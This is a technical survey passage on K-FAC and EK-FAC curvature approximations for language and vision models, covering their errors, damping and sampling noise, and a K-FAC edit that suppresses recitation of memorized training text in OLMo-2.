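Checking the total curvature would not reveal this problem. *LSVD* (2026), which compresses vision-language models, divides the total curvature of a layer's empirical Fisher by the total that K-FAC predicts. A ratio above 1 means K-FAC's curvatures are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. In the example, both totals equal 1, so the ratio is 1 even though all four individual curvatures are wrong.

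### Token positions in transformers

A transformer applies the same weight matrix at every token position, so the gradient for a whole text is the sum of gₜaₜᵀ over all positions t. Squaring this sum produces products between different positions as well as within each one, and K-FAC needs another approximation to handle the products between positions.

Eschenhagen and colleagues distinguish two options. K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example and drops the products between positions. K-FAC-reduce averages the activations over a text and sums the gradients before forming A and G. Language-model studies have generally used K-FAC-expand, and Eschenhagen and colleagues note that early studies did so without discussing the choice.

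Dropping the products between positions would be harmless if each prediction depended only on the matrix's output at its own position, but attention moves information between positions. Suppose a prediction depends on two positions, with a = g = e₁ at one and a = g = e₂ at the other. The gradient is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, so the true curvature is 2 for raising the two weights with nonzero gradient equally and 0 for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. Without the products between positions, both curvatures become 1.

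*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes how large the effect can become. The average square of the sum of the gradients at T positions is T times that of a single position if the gradients are independent with mean zero, and T² times if they are identical. Directions tied to grammatical roles might be close to the independent case, while directions tied to the topic of a text might be closer to the identical one. If refusal depends on what a whole request is about, K-FAC-expand may rank the directions for refusal too low relative to those for grammar.

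K-FAC-reduce is faster than K-FAC-expand but not clearly better. On a small GPT-2-style model, it took 70% as long. In *Mind the Approximation*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) used both versions to compress an image-recognition transformer. The model compressed with K-FAC-expand classified 75.9% of images correctly, compared with 67.0% for K-FAC-reduce, even though K-FAC-reduce matched the empirical Fisher slightly better. They suggest that the products between positions reflect the fixed layout of images and help little in choosing what to compress. Positions in text have no such fixed meaning, so the result may not carry over to language models.

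### Measuring the eigenvalues again

K-FAC can assign the wrong curvature to a direction even when the direction is right. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. The method keeps the directions uvᵀ but replaces the products λμ with new eigenvalues. It makes a second pass over the data to compute the gradient matrices D, and each direction's new eigenvalue is the average of (uᵀDv)² over those matrices.

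In the example with two kinds of input, the four eigenvectors stay the same and the new eigenvalues are 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.3. EK-FAC recovers the Fisher block exactly because K-FAC's eigenvectors were already correct.

George and colleagues prove that these averages are the best possible eigenvalues for the given directions when error is measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix. In the basis of directions uvᵀ, the new eigenvalues equal the true block's diagonal entries, and no choice of eigenvalues can affect the entries off the diagonal. EK-FAC is therefore never further from the true block than K-FAC by this measure. George and colleagues caution that its inverse may still be a worse approximation of the true inverse than K-FAC's.

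EK-FAC needs only one extra pass over the data, but it must store an eigenvalue for each direction. For the 4096 by 11008 matrix, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues together take about four times as much memory as the weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reduced this memory use for its largest models by dividing each layer's matrices into smaller blocks, which left more of the curvature between weights out of the approximation.

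That work also used EK-FAC to correct part of the error from treating tokens as independent. It computed A and G under that assumption, but measured the eigenvalues with gradients summed over the whole text. Each eigenvalue therefore includes the products of gradients from different positions, so the curvature along each uvᵀ is correct for the sampled data.

### When the eigenvectors are wrong

EK-FAC can change the curvature it assigns to a direction but cannot rotate the direction. Suppose the two kinds of example each have probability 0.5. A and G are then both half the identity matrix, for which every nonzero vector is an eigenvector, so the eigendecomposition might return (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead of e₁ and e₂. EK-FAC correctly measures a curvature of 0.25 along each of the four directions built from these vectors, and its approximation therefore assigns 0.25 to every direction.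 The true curvature is 0.5 along e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, and 0 along e₁e₂ᵀ and e₂e₁ᵀ.

Choosing better eigenvectors would fix that case, but sometimes no choice of eigenvectors works. In the example with two token positions, the steepest direction raises two weights together and has a curvature of 2. No direction of the form uvᵀ has a curvature above 1, so EK-FAC would miss the steepest direction whatever u and v it used. The same could happen with behaviors that need several input patterns to produce several different outputs.

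The problem comes from the form of the approximation, not from sampling noise, so more data would not solve it. Wang and colleagues note that there is no simple way to make EK-FAC more accurate with more computation. Some of the evidence that its directions are useful comes from a test by George and colleagues on a small digit-recognition network, where gradient components were far less correlated along the directions uvᵀ than along individual weights.

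Researchers can still check K-FAC's estimate for any single candidate direction against the exact Fisher curvature. Martens and Grosse did something similar during training, using K-FAC to choose the direction of each step and the exact Fisher matrix to set its length. Without this correction, they had to add a large constant to the curvature to keep the steps from making the network worse. When locating behaviors, researchers can use an exact check to identify candidates that K-FAC ranked too high, but not to find directions missing from the K-FAC candidates.

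### The activation method inside K-FAC

The matrix A depends only on activations. Its entries are the average products of pairs of activations, so its leading eigenvectors are the directions along which the activations are largest on average. Principal component analysis uses the same calculation, except that K-FAC does not subtract the mean. A large mean activation can therefore produce a direction with a high μ.

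Neither the loss nor the labels affect A. If researchers compute curvature on the same texts for two losses, such as one for refusal and one for general prediction, A stays the same and only G changes. For any fixed u, K-FAC ranks the directions uvᵀ only by the size of the activations along v. EK-FAC can change this ranking, but each v is still an eigenvector of A.

A alone is useful for some purposes. Thoma and colleagues describe a compression method, SVD-LLM, that uses the activation matrix without gradients to decide which parts of a weight matrix to keep. This amounts to K-FAC with G replaced by the identity matrix, so it measures how much the layer's output changes but not whether the change affects the model's predictions.

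The leading eigenvectors also carry information about the task. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated A and G from small samples of different language tasks, with 32 examples per task in one test. The leading eigenvectors overlapped more for related tasks than for unrelated ones. The similarity score averages the overlap for A with the overlap for G, so it does not show how much each matrix contributes.

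A direction can therefore rank highly in K-FAC mainly because the activations along it are large. Researchers can test for this by ranking the same directions by μ alone and removing an equal number from each list. If both removals affect the behavior equally, the gradients did not help locate it.

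## How large the approximation errors are, and what happens at scale

K-FAC can be accurate enough for one purpose and misleading for another, because its error differs between the curvature matrix itself, the product of the matrix's inverse with a vector, and the ranking of weight directions from steep to flat. Locating a behavior requires the ranking, but most published measurements concern products with the inverse, because influence functions use them. The flattest directions dominate those products.

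### Errors in the matrix, the inverse and the ranking

Suppose a loss has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 along three perpendicular directions. Three methods find the right directions but estimate the curvatures differently. The table gives each error as a percentage of the size of the true matrix or inverse, using the Frobenius norm.

| Estimated curvatures | Error in the matrix | Error in the inverse | Ranking |
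|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.001 | 0.009% | 900% | Correct |
| 50, 0.5, 0.005 | 50% | 100% | Correct |
| 100, 0.01, 1 | 1.4% | 140% | Last two directions swapped |

The matrix error depends mostly on the largest curvature, and the inverse error on the smallest. Halving every curvature does not harm a search for a behavior, because the ranking of the directions stays the same. The estimate in the last row has a much smaller matrix error, but using it to discard the flattest direction would remove the wrong one.

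Minimizing the matrix error can even hide a rare behavior completely. *FastKron* (2026), which uses curvature to store language models in fewer bits, points out that the exact curvature of a weight matrix is an average of Kronecker products and usually not a Kronecker product itself. Researchers can replace K-FAC's product of averages with the Kronecker product that has the smallest matrix error. In the earlier example of a layer that handles two kinds of input with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, this reduces the error in the Frobenius norm from 0.42 to 0.3. But the best-fitting product also gives the direction for the rarer kind of input a curvature of 0 instead of 0.3, so the weights used for that input look irrelevant.

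Theory offers little help in predicting which errors will be small, so their size has to be measured experimentally. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) notes that Martens and Grosse justified K-FAC's separation of activations from gradients by its accuracy in practice, and did not prove that it is a good approximation under any particular measure.

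### Measurements in small networks

Hong and colleagues measured the error from each approximation step in networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks with one, four or eight hidden layers on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks used the smooth activation function tanh, which ensures that the Hessian includes the residual term R, the part that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out.

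Their first score measures the error in the inverse. They took the gradient v of a training example, multiplied it by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how closely the result matched v:

error = mean of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

The second score, the linear data-modeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in output when models are retrained on subsets of the data. For each setting, Hong and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each, about 5,000 retrainings.

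More accurate curvature generally gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did best on both scores, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version (which drops the curvature between layers), EK-FAC and K-FAC. The next table shows how much each of the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the gap between them, for networks with eight hidden layers. The three numbers in each cell are for 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data).

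| Approximation step | Share of the added error | Share of the lost LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5%, 2.6%, 0.04% | 72%, 19%, 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7%, 12.6%, 8.3% | 13%, 26%, 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6%, 26.8%, 50.7% | −2%, 30%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2%, 58.1%, 41.0% | 18%, 24%, 39% |

At 10 and 100 epochs, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC contributed the most error. This error comes entirely from K-FAC's eigenvalues, so re-measuring them removes it. At 1,000 epochs, half of the error came from the eigenvectors that the two methods share, and re-measuring the eigenvalues doesn't change those.

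After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added only 3.5% of the error but accounted for 72% of the lost LDS. (The negative entry in the same column means EK-FAC predicted slightly better than the block-diagonal matrix.) A small error in the inverse can therefore cause most of the loss in LDS if it falls on directions that matter for the predictions. The residual term was largest early in training, when the networks still fitted their examples poorly. A language model is hard to match to any of these stages because it trains on far more text but passes over most of it only a few times.

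Curvature between layers mattered more in deeper networks. At 100 epochs, dropping it caused 6.6% of the error in networks with one hidden layer, 9.2% with four and 12.6% with eight, and its share of the lost LDS rose from 9% to 26%. These networks had 16 units per layer. In networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units, the share was about 20%, so depth is not the only influence. Dropping this curvature may do less harm in language models, because they have many more outputs than the digit networks, which had ten, and a theoretical argument holds that links between layers fade as the number of outputs grows.

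Hong and colleagues measured how much the top fifth of eigenvectors by curvature in each exact block overlapped with K-FAC's. The overlap increased during training but fell markedly with depth. K-FAC may therefore give worse candidate directions for locating behaviors in deep networks, even if researchers estimate the curvature along those directions well.

The error measure penalizes underestimates of curvature much more than overestimates. If an approximation has the right directions but estimates the curvature h along one of them as ĥ, the squared error along that direction is (h/ĥ − 1)². An overestimate adds at most 1, while a hundredfold underestimate adds 9,801, so the score mainly reflects directions that the approximation makes far too flat.

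Hong and colleagues also left out of the inverse every direction whose estimated eigenvalue was below 0.0001 in magnitude. This cutoff can remove different directions from each approximation, so another value might change the shares, but they did not vary it. They tested one dataset and no transformers. Transformers may well be harder to approximate because their loss depends on several token positions jointly, and *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) expects Kronecker approximations to be less accurate in that case.

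### Damping and iterative correction

Before inverting a curvature matrix, researchers often add a small constant λ to every eigenvalue, which is known as damping. Along a direction with curvature h, this changes the inverse from 1/h to 1/(h + λ). With λ = 0.01, the inverse is almost unchanged for a curvature of 100, but it drops from 1,000 to about 91 for a curvature of 0.001. Researchers accept this error along nearly flat directions to keep those directions from overwhelming the result.

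Adding the same constant to every eigenvalue of the full approximation does not change their ranking. However, some versions of K-FAC add a constant to the eigenvalues of the two small matrices before multiplying them, which can change the ranking. Suppose one direction has factor eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, and another has 0.02 and 0.02. Their products are 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the second direction ranks higher. After adding 0.01 to each factor eigenvalue, the products are about 0.0102 and 0.0009, so the first direction ranks higher.

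Wang and colleagues developed a method called ASTRA that removes much of EK-FAC's error from products with the inverse. It starts from EK-FAC's estimate x of the product with a vector v and corrects it repeatedly:

x ← x − α(P + κI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v].

Here G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, P is the EK-FAC approximation, α is the step size and κ is a second damping constant. The term in square brackets is the remaining error, which ASTRA estimates with a fresh batch of data at each step. EK-FAC's inverse converts this error into a correction. The EK-FAC approximation can be rough because the products with G determine the solution ASTRA converges to. In experiments, ASTRA needed at most a few hundred steps instead of thousands.

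These corrections improved the LDS in almost all of Wang and colleagues' tests, the largest of which used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights in its smallest version. The biggest gain was for an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC makes additional assumptions. Its LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged predictions over several trained models. Errors in the inverse had evidently been lowering EK-FAC's scores.

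They also showed that stopping the uncorrected iteration early is risky, because stopping after J steps of size α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. If the largest curvature is 100, the step size can be at most about 0.01, so stopping after 100 steps is like adding 1 to the damping. The answer is already accurate in steep directions by then, but its components in directions with curvatures far below 1 are only a small fraction of their correct size.

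To test whether those directions matter, Wang and colleagues restricted influence functions for two image datasets to directions with estimated curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only the steepest directions lowered the LDS considerably, and including flatter ones raised it again. An approximation can therefore score badly on influence functions even if it identifies the steepest directions correctly. This is less of a problem for behaviors that many inputs share than for memorized passages and rare behaviors, which tend to depend on directions that look flat on average, where the approximation is least reliable.

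ASTRA corrects the product of the inverse with one chosen vector at a time. It does not produce a better list of directions to rank, so it does not solve this problem for localization.

### Sampling and rounding errors

Both K-FAC matrices are averages over a sample of text, so a small sample can give a misleading ranking even if K-FAC's assumptions hold. An average of n outer products has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. If researchers use 100 refusals of 20 tokens each, the activation matrix for a layer with 11,008 inputs has at most 2,000 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 9,008 directions look perfectly flat because no activation in the sample had a component along them.

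Estimates from larger samples are still noisy. Suppose all the true eigenvalues of a d × d matrix equal 1. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, the eigenvalues estimated from n independent samples will range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With four samples per dimension, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so the steepest direction looks nine times as steep as the flattest, even though all directions are equally steep. K-FAC multiplies the eigenvalues of two such matrices, which can turn a ninefold difference into an 81-fold one.

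With 100 samples per dimension, the range for one matrix narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. For a layer with 11,008 inputs, this takes 1.1 million tokens, and probably more in practice, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Sampling noise also partly determines which directions look steepest. Re-measuring their eigenvalues on different text removes the resulting bias, but EK-FAC's second pass does not, because it uses the same text.

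Sampling labels from the model adds further noise, which is worst where the model is confident. In the earlier example of a model that gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.999, nearly all of the curvature comes from the rare samples where the label is the other token. In a sample of 100 such positions, the other token has a 90% chance of never appearing, which makes the estimate a thousand times too low. If it appears once, the estimate is ten times too high.

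A model that reliably refuses makes many predictions like this, so small sets of refusals are especially prone to the problem. Researchers can reduce the noise by drawing several labels at each position. When checking a single direction, they can avoid it by using exact Gauss-Newton products, which use the predicted probabilities instead of sampled labels.

Rounding limits how finely researchers can rank the flattest directions. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it cannot reliably resolve eigenvalues smaller than about a ten-millionth of the largest one in the same matrix. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, keeps only two or three digits. Rounding can also make a tiny positive eigenvalue negative. Researchers may be able to tell that a group of directions is nearly flat, but the order within the group can be arbitrary.

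### Direct checks in transformers

Published checks of Kronecker factoring against exact curvature in transformers appear to stop at 350 million weights, although researchers have measured exact curvature in models as large as Pythia-1B, which has about a billion. The most detailed check is in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* by Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million and 350 million weights to test a new optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights during training). In each model, they examined 18 weight matrices from early, middle and late layers.

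They first tested the eigenvalues. They rotated the gradients into the eigenvectors of an input-side matrix, then compared the average square of each entry with the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The two would be equal if K-FAC's separation of activations from gradients were exact. The relative error averaged 0.162 in the smaller model and 0.147 in the larger one, so it did not grow with model size over this range. It stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 throughout the smaller model's training.

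The errors behind these averages vary widely by type of matrix. They were below 0.03 for the matrices that compute attention values and attention outputs, between 0.035 and 0.154 for MLP matrices, and between 0.35 and 0.79 for the matrices that compute attention keys, which help determine where each head attends. Yu and colleagues point out that gradients for the keys pass through the attention softmax and a transformation that encodes token positions. K-FAC's eigenvalues are therefore more reliable in a search limited to MLPs than in one that also ranks key matrices.

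The second test measured how well several curvature estimates aligned with each layer's exact Gauss-Newton matrix, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. In the smaller model, an estimate that used eigenvectors from both the input and output sides averaged 0.507, compared with 0.090 for a purely diagonal estimate. Kronecker factoring therefore captured far more of the curvature than the diagonal did, though the match was still loose. The scores may understate the match because the optimizers use square roots of their curvature estimates, so even a perfect estimate could score below 1.

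Simplifying the eigenvalues to products of row and column numbers lowered the alignment by only about 0.005. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that eigenvalues caused most of K-FAC's error. The results probably differ because alignment gives most weight to steep directions, while the inverse gives most weight to flat ones. If so, K-FAC's eigenvalues may be adequate for finding the steepest directions in a matrix but poor for distinguishing among the flat ones.

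Most of the alignment came from the input side. Using only the input-side eigenvectors gave 0.347, compared with 0.132 for the output-side ones. The input-side matrix averages products of activations, weighted by the size of the gradients, so this result supports the concern that a K-FAC ranking may largely reflect which activations are large. That makes it more important to compare the K-FAC ranking with one based on activations alone.

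Other recent work checks different parts of the problem:

- *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the five steepest eigenvectors of the exact Hessian with the leading directions of the gradients. Such a comparison of directions is close to what localization needs, but the model was a two-layer transformer only 64 units wide.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured the exact curvature along training steps in a model with 124 million weights, which they describe as among the largest sizes in such studies. For the widely used optimizer Adam, a second-order estimate closely matched the actual change in loss. For another optimizer, Muon, the contribution from curvature between layers fell rapidly during training, so ignoring it may do less harm in trained transformers than the digit networks suggest.
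- *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) applies a sum of several Kronecker products to language models with up to a billion weights and beyond. Its comparison with an exact Hessian, however, uses a two-layer network trained on artificial data.

### Ranking across layers in a 7-billion-weight model

The evidence for larger models is less direct. *LSVD* computes its ratio of measured to predicted total curvature for individual attention heads in LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that processes images and text. The ratio was close to 1 for some of the query matrices, which attention heads use to search for information, so K-FAC got their total curvature about right. For others the ratio exceeded 2, and in several layers it approached 3, meaning that K-FAC underestimated the curvature by a factor of almost 3. The ratio also varied between heads in the same layer.

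These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose K-FAC estimates a curvature of 5 for a direction in a head with a ratio of 1, and a curvature of 3 for a direction in a head with a ratio of 3. If each direction is typical of its head, the true values are 5 and 9. Multiplying every estimate by its head's ratio would not reliably fix the ranking, because the ratio is an average over all directions in the head, and individual directions can fall above or below it.

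The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of K-FAC's error. Both totals use labels from the data, so the ratio measures how well K-FAC approximates the empirical Fisher rather than the true one. The empirical total also uses the gradient of each whole sample, so part of the gap may come from products between token positions, which K-FAC often leaves out, rather than from averaging activations and gradients separately.

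A compression experiment shows that the problem matters in practice. *LSVD* splits each head's query, key and value matrices into components and keeps only some of them. With a fixed budget, keeping the same number everywhere gave three LLaVA models an average accuracy of 59.5% on science questions with images. Ranking all components together by K-FAC's estimates of how much removing each one would increase the loss raised the average to 61.0%, but lowered accuracy for one of the models. Re-scoring the components with actual gradients raised the average to 68.9%, close to the uncompressed models' 70.3%.

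These scores estimate how much the loss rises when a component is removed. That increase does not depend on how the weights are scaled between layers, so the scaling problem that affects raw curvature does not explain why the K-FAC ranking failed. Re-scoring recovered most of the accuracy, so K-FAC seems to have found useful components but estimated their importance poorly. To compare layers, researchers can likewise use K-FAC to propose components and then measure the effect of each one with gradients from the whole model.

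## Separating memorized text from general skills with K-FAC

Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to find the weights that language models use to recite training text. Deleting the flattest directions from a few weight matrices stopped most of the recitation and left logical reasoning almost intact, but it damaged arithmetic and the recall of rare facts. Other researchers have since used flat directions to store new information without disturbing a model's existing abilities.

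### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorization to sharp rather than flat curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured how sharply an image classifier's loss curves around each training image. In one test they mislabeled 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that the network had to memorize the false labels. A mislabeled image then had higher curvature than a correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time.

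*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) added a theoretical bound on memorization. An example's memorization score is how much more likely a network is to label it correctly if the training data include it. Under assumptions about the data and the training method, this score is at most the example's expected curvature divided by the largest possible loss, plus a constant. The bound limits how strongly a network can memorize a low-curvature example, but it does not imply that networks memorize every high-curvature one.

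Both studies measured curvature with respect to the input image rather than the weights. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this difference but consider it unimportant for their argument. The two kinds of curvature are related, at least in the first layer. If K is the Hessian of the loss with respect to that layer's output Wx, then the Hessian is WᵀKW with respect to the input x and K ⊗ xxᵀ with respect to the weights W. Both curvatures therefore tend to be large when K is large.

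The relationship may not hold for fully trained language models, because they recite passages with near certainty and cross-entropy is flat when a model is confident. Garg and colleagues averaged curvature over all of training, including the period before the network became confident.

The loss on a memorized text can curve sharply in a direction where the average loss over many texts is nearly flat. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, all of which use a shared direction with curvature 1. The model has memorized ten of them, and each of those ten also has curvature 50 in a direction that no other text uses. Averaged over the dataset, the shared direction still has curvature 1, but each of the ten other directions has only 50/1,000 = 0.05.

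Averaging over examples dilutes the sharp directions of each one. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher matrix.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. For one image at a time, they computed a Fisher matrix and removed that image's steepest directions from the weights. The network was more likely to stop predicting the image's label if the image was noise than if it was a photograph.

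Removing nine directions for a photograph only lowered accuracy on test photographs from 84.3% to 83.1%. But removing nine directions for a noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Memorized examples therefore shared some directions, unlike in the simplified example above.

### The edit

Merullo and colleagues worked with OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, which allowed them to search for passages the models had memorized. They edited the 7-billion-weight model in four steps:

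1. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and computed the K-FAC matrices A and G for its MLP weight matrices, with labels sampled from the model's predictions.
2. They rewrote each weight matrix W in terms of the eigenvectors of A and G. If these are the columns of U_A and U_G, the new matrix is C = U_GᵀWU_A. Its entry Cᵢⱼ measures how much of the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ the weight matrix contains.
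3. They ranked all the directions by λᵢμⱼ, K-FAC's estimate of curvature, and kept the steepest ones until these accounted for 60% of the total.
4. They set the remaining entries of C to zero and converted the result back into a weight matrix: W′ = U_G(C ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ. Here M contains a 1 for each direction kept and a 0 for each one removed, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

They applied this to layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. In each, they edited the up and gate projections, the two MLP matrices that read from the residual stream. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

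Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean keeping far fewer than 60% of the directions. In the example with 1,000 texts, the total curvature is 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. The shared direction alone accounts for 67% of it, so the edit would delete all ten directions for memorized texts.

The ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ. The reasoning behind Optimal Brain Damage implies that deleting a direction raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so deleting a moderately flat direction with a large coefficient can raise the loss more than deleting a steep one with a tiny coefficient. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to replicate the edit that has posted code but no results, proposes ranking directions by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead. This ranking would probably do less damage to general performance, but it might also leave in place some of the directions used for recitation.

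### How much recitation the edit removed

The main test used passages from Dolma, part of the model's training text. The model received 64 tokens of a passage and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. Before the edit, the model completed almost all of the passages and quotations.

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. They also tested a singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses only the weights. The table shows the percentage of passages each model still reproduced exactly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better.

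| Model | Edit | Dolma passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The necessity test measures the fraction of a behavior lost after removal. The K-FAC edit of the larger model scores 0.97 for Dolma passages and 0.84 for quotations. These scores are based on exact recitation, so one wrong token counts as a failure. Even by a looser standard, the edited model matched at least three quarters of the tokens in only 8.8% of the Dolma passages and 23.8% of the quotations.

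The quotations also test generalization well, because neither BalancedSubnet nor the tuning of the K-FAC edit used them. BalancedSubnet had mostly learned to suppress the kind of passage on its list, often by producing nonsense, such as "measure" repeated over and over. The K-FAC edit usually produced a fluent but different continuation.

The edited model still recited some memorized text, such as the preamble to the United States Constitution, which it continued correctly. This fits the averaging explanation, since text that appears in many documents is less likely to depend on directions that look flat. Merullo and colleagues also tried positional changes to the prompts, which can bring back text that seems to have been removed from a model. With these changes, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, though BalancedSubnet showed a similar increase.

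The researchers do not claim to have erased the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring it back. The necessity score therefore applies only to the model immediately after the edit.

### Damage to other skills

The edit affected some skills much more than others. The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy after the edit as a percentage of its original accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy retained |
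|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

On the selectivity test, the K-FAC edit scores 0.99 if the only control is OpenBookQA, a set of science questions on which accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.0%. With GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the score drops to 0.74 because accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. BalancedSubnet, the supervised method, lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 61.0% and scores 0.91 by the same calculation. So if arithmetic counts as a skill to preserve, the K-FAC edit is much less selective than BalancedSubnet.

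The edited model's mathematical errors were often limited to arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On Boolean expressions, which require logic but no arithmetic, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Facts that appear often in training text survived better than rare ones. Accuracy barely changed on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on questions about company CEOs. Averaging would produce this pattern, because fewer texts depend on the weights that store a rare fact.

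Merullo and colleagues could partly predict the damage by looking at the model's activations. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized text produced 23.1% stronger activations than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26% stronger activations than memorized text along the steepest tenth. In the layers they edited, the activations for simple arithmetic resembled those for memorized text, but those for science questions with a supporting fact did not.

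This similarity could arise because the model memorized the answers to arithmetic problems, or because it calculates them using precise mechanisms that few other texts need. Weights used in either way would have low curvature on average, and Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. Low average curvature can therefore identify weights with a narrow use, but it can't distinguish recitation from a specialized skill.

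### The singular value baseline and the need for labels

An SVD writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms suvᵀ, where the singular value s gives the size of each term. Deleting the smallest terms is a baseline that requires no gradients, loss or text. On a model with 7 billion weights, it nearly tied with K-FAC. Compared with K-FAC, it left the model reciting Dolma passages slightly less and quotations slightly more, with slightly lower perplexity.

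Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest terms may align with the most frequent activations, so size and curvature would select similar directions, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the smaller model, where it reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the SVD. The SVD-edited models also occasionally produced incoherent text. Comparisons with random directions and with a ranking by activations alone would still be needed.

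Computing curvature requires no labels, but the K-FAC edit also needed a small set of passages known to be memorized. Goodfire explains that the researchers used these passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They tried individual layers and combinations of up to three, keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature.

The result is harder to reproduce because the original paper does not list which layers to edit in a 1-billion-weight model. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, omrifahn had to guess them.

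### Evidence from vision models

Image classifiers offer a clearer test than language models because researchers can control exactly what a network has to memorize. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on the full set. They then kept 75% of the curvature in the MLPs of the first and last layers.

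After the curvature-based edit, the model gave the false label for 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, which closed just under half of the gap to a model trained without false labels. A simpler edit using SVD suppressed the false labels equally well but recovered fewer correct labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

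In the closest independent replication, Bernstein and colleagues used an image classifier small enough that they could compute the exact Fisher matrix for each layer. When they kept only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got less than 30% of the memorized noise images right. The separation between memorized and general content therefore does not come only from K-FAC's errors.

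In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as Bernstein and colleagues kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs false labels. Directions computed only from correctly labeled images separated memorized labels from general skill across the whole network. When the sample included mislabeled images, the separation disappeared for the network as a whole but remained in some layers. Choosing a clean sample requires knowing which examples the network had to memorize, which is a second way the method can depend on labels.

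They also measured which images contributed curvature to each direction. Ordinary photographs contributed most of the curvature in steep directions, and noise images contributed most of it in flat ones, as the averaging explanation predicts. But when some photographs had false labels, the mislabeled and correctly labeled ones contributed in the same proportion to steep and flat directions. The averaging explanation may therefore apply to only some kinds of memorization.

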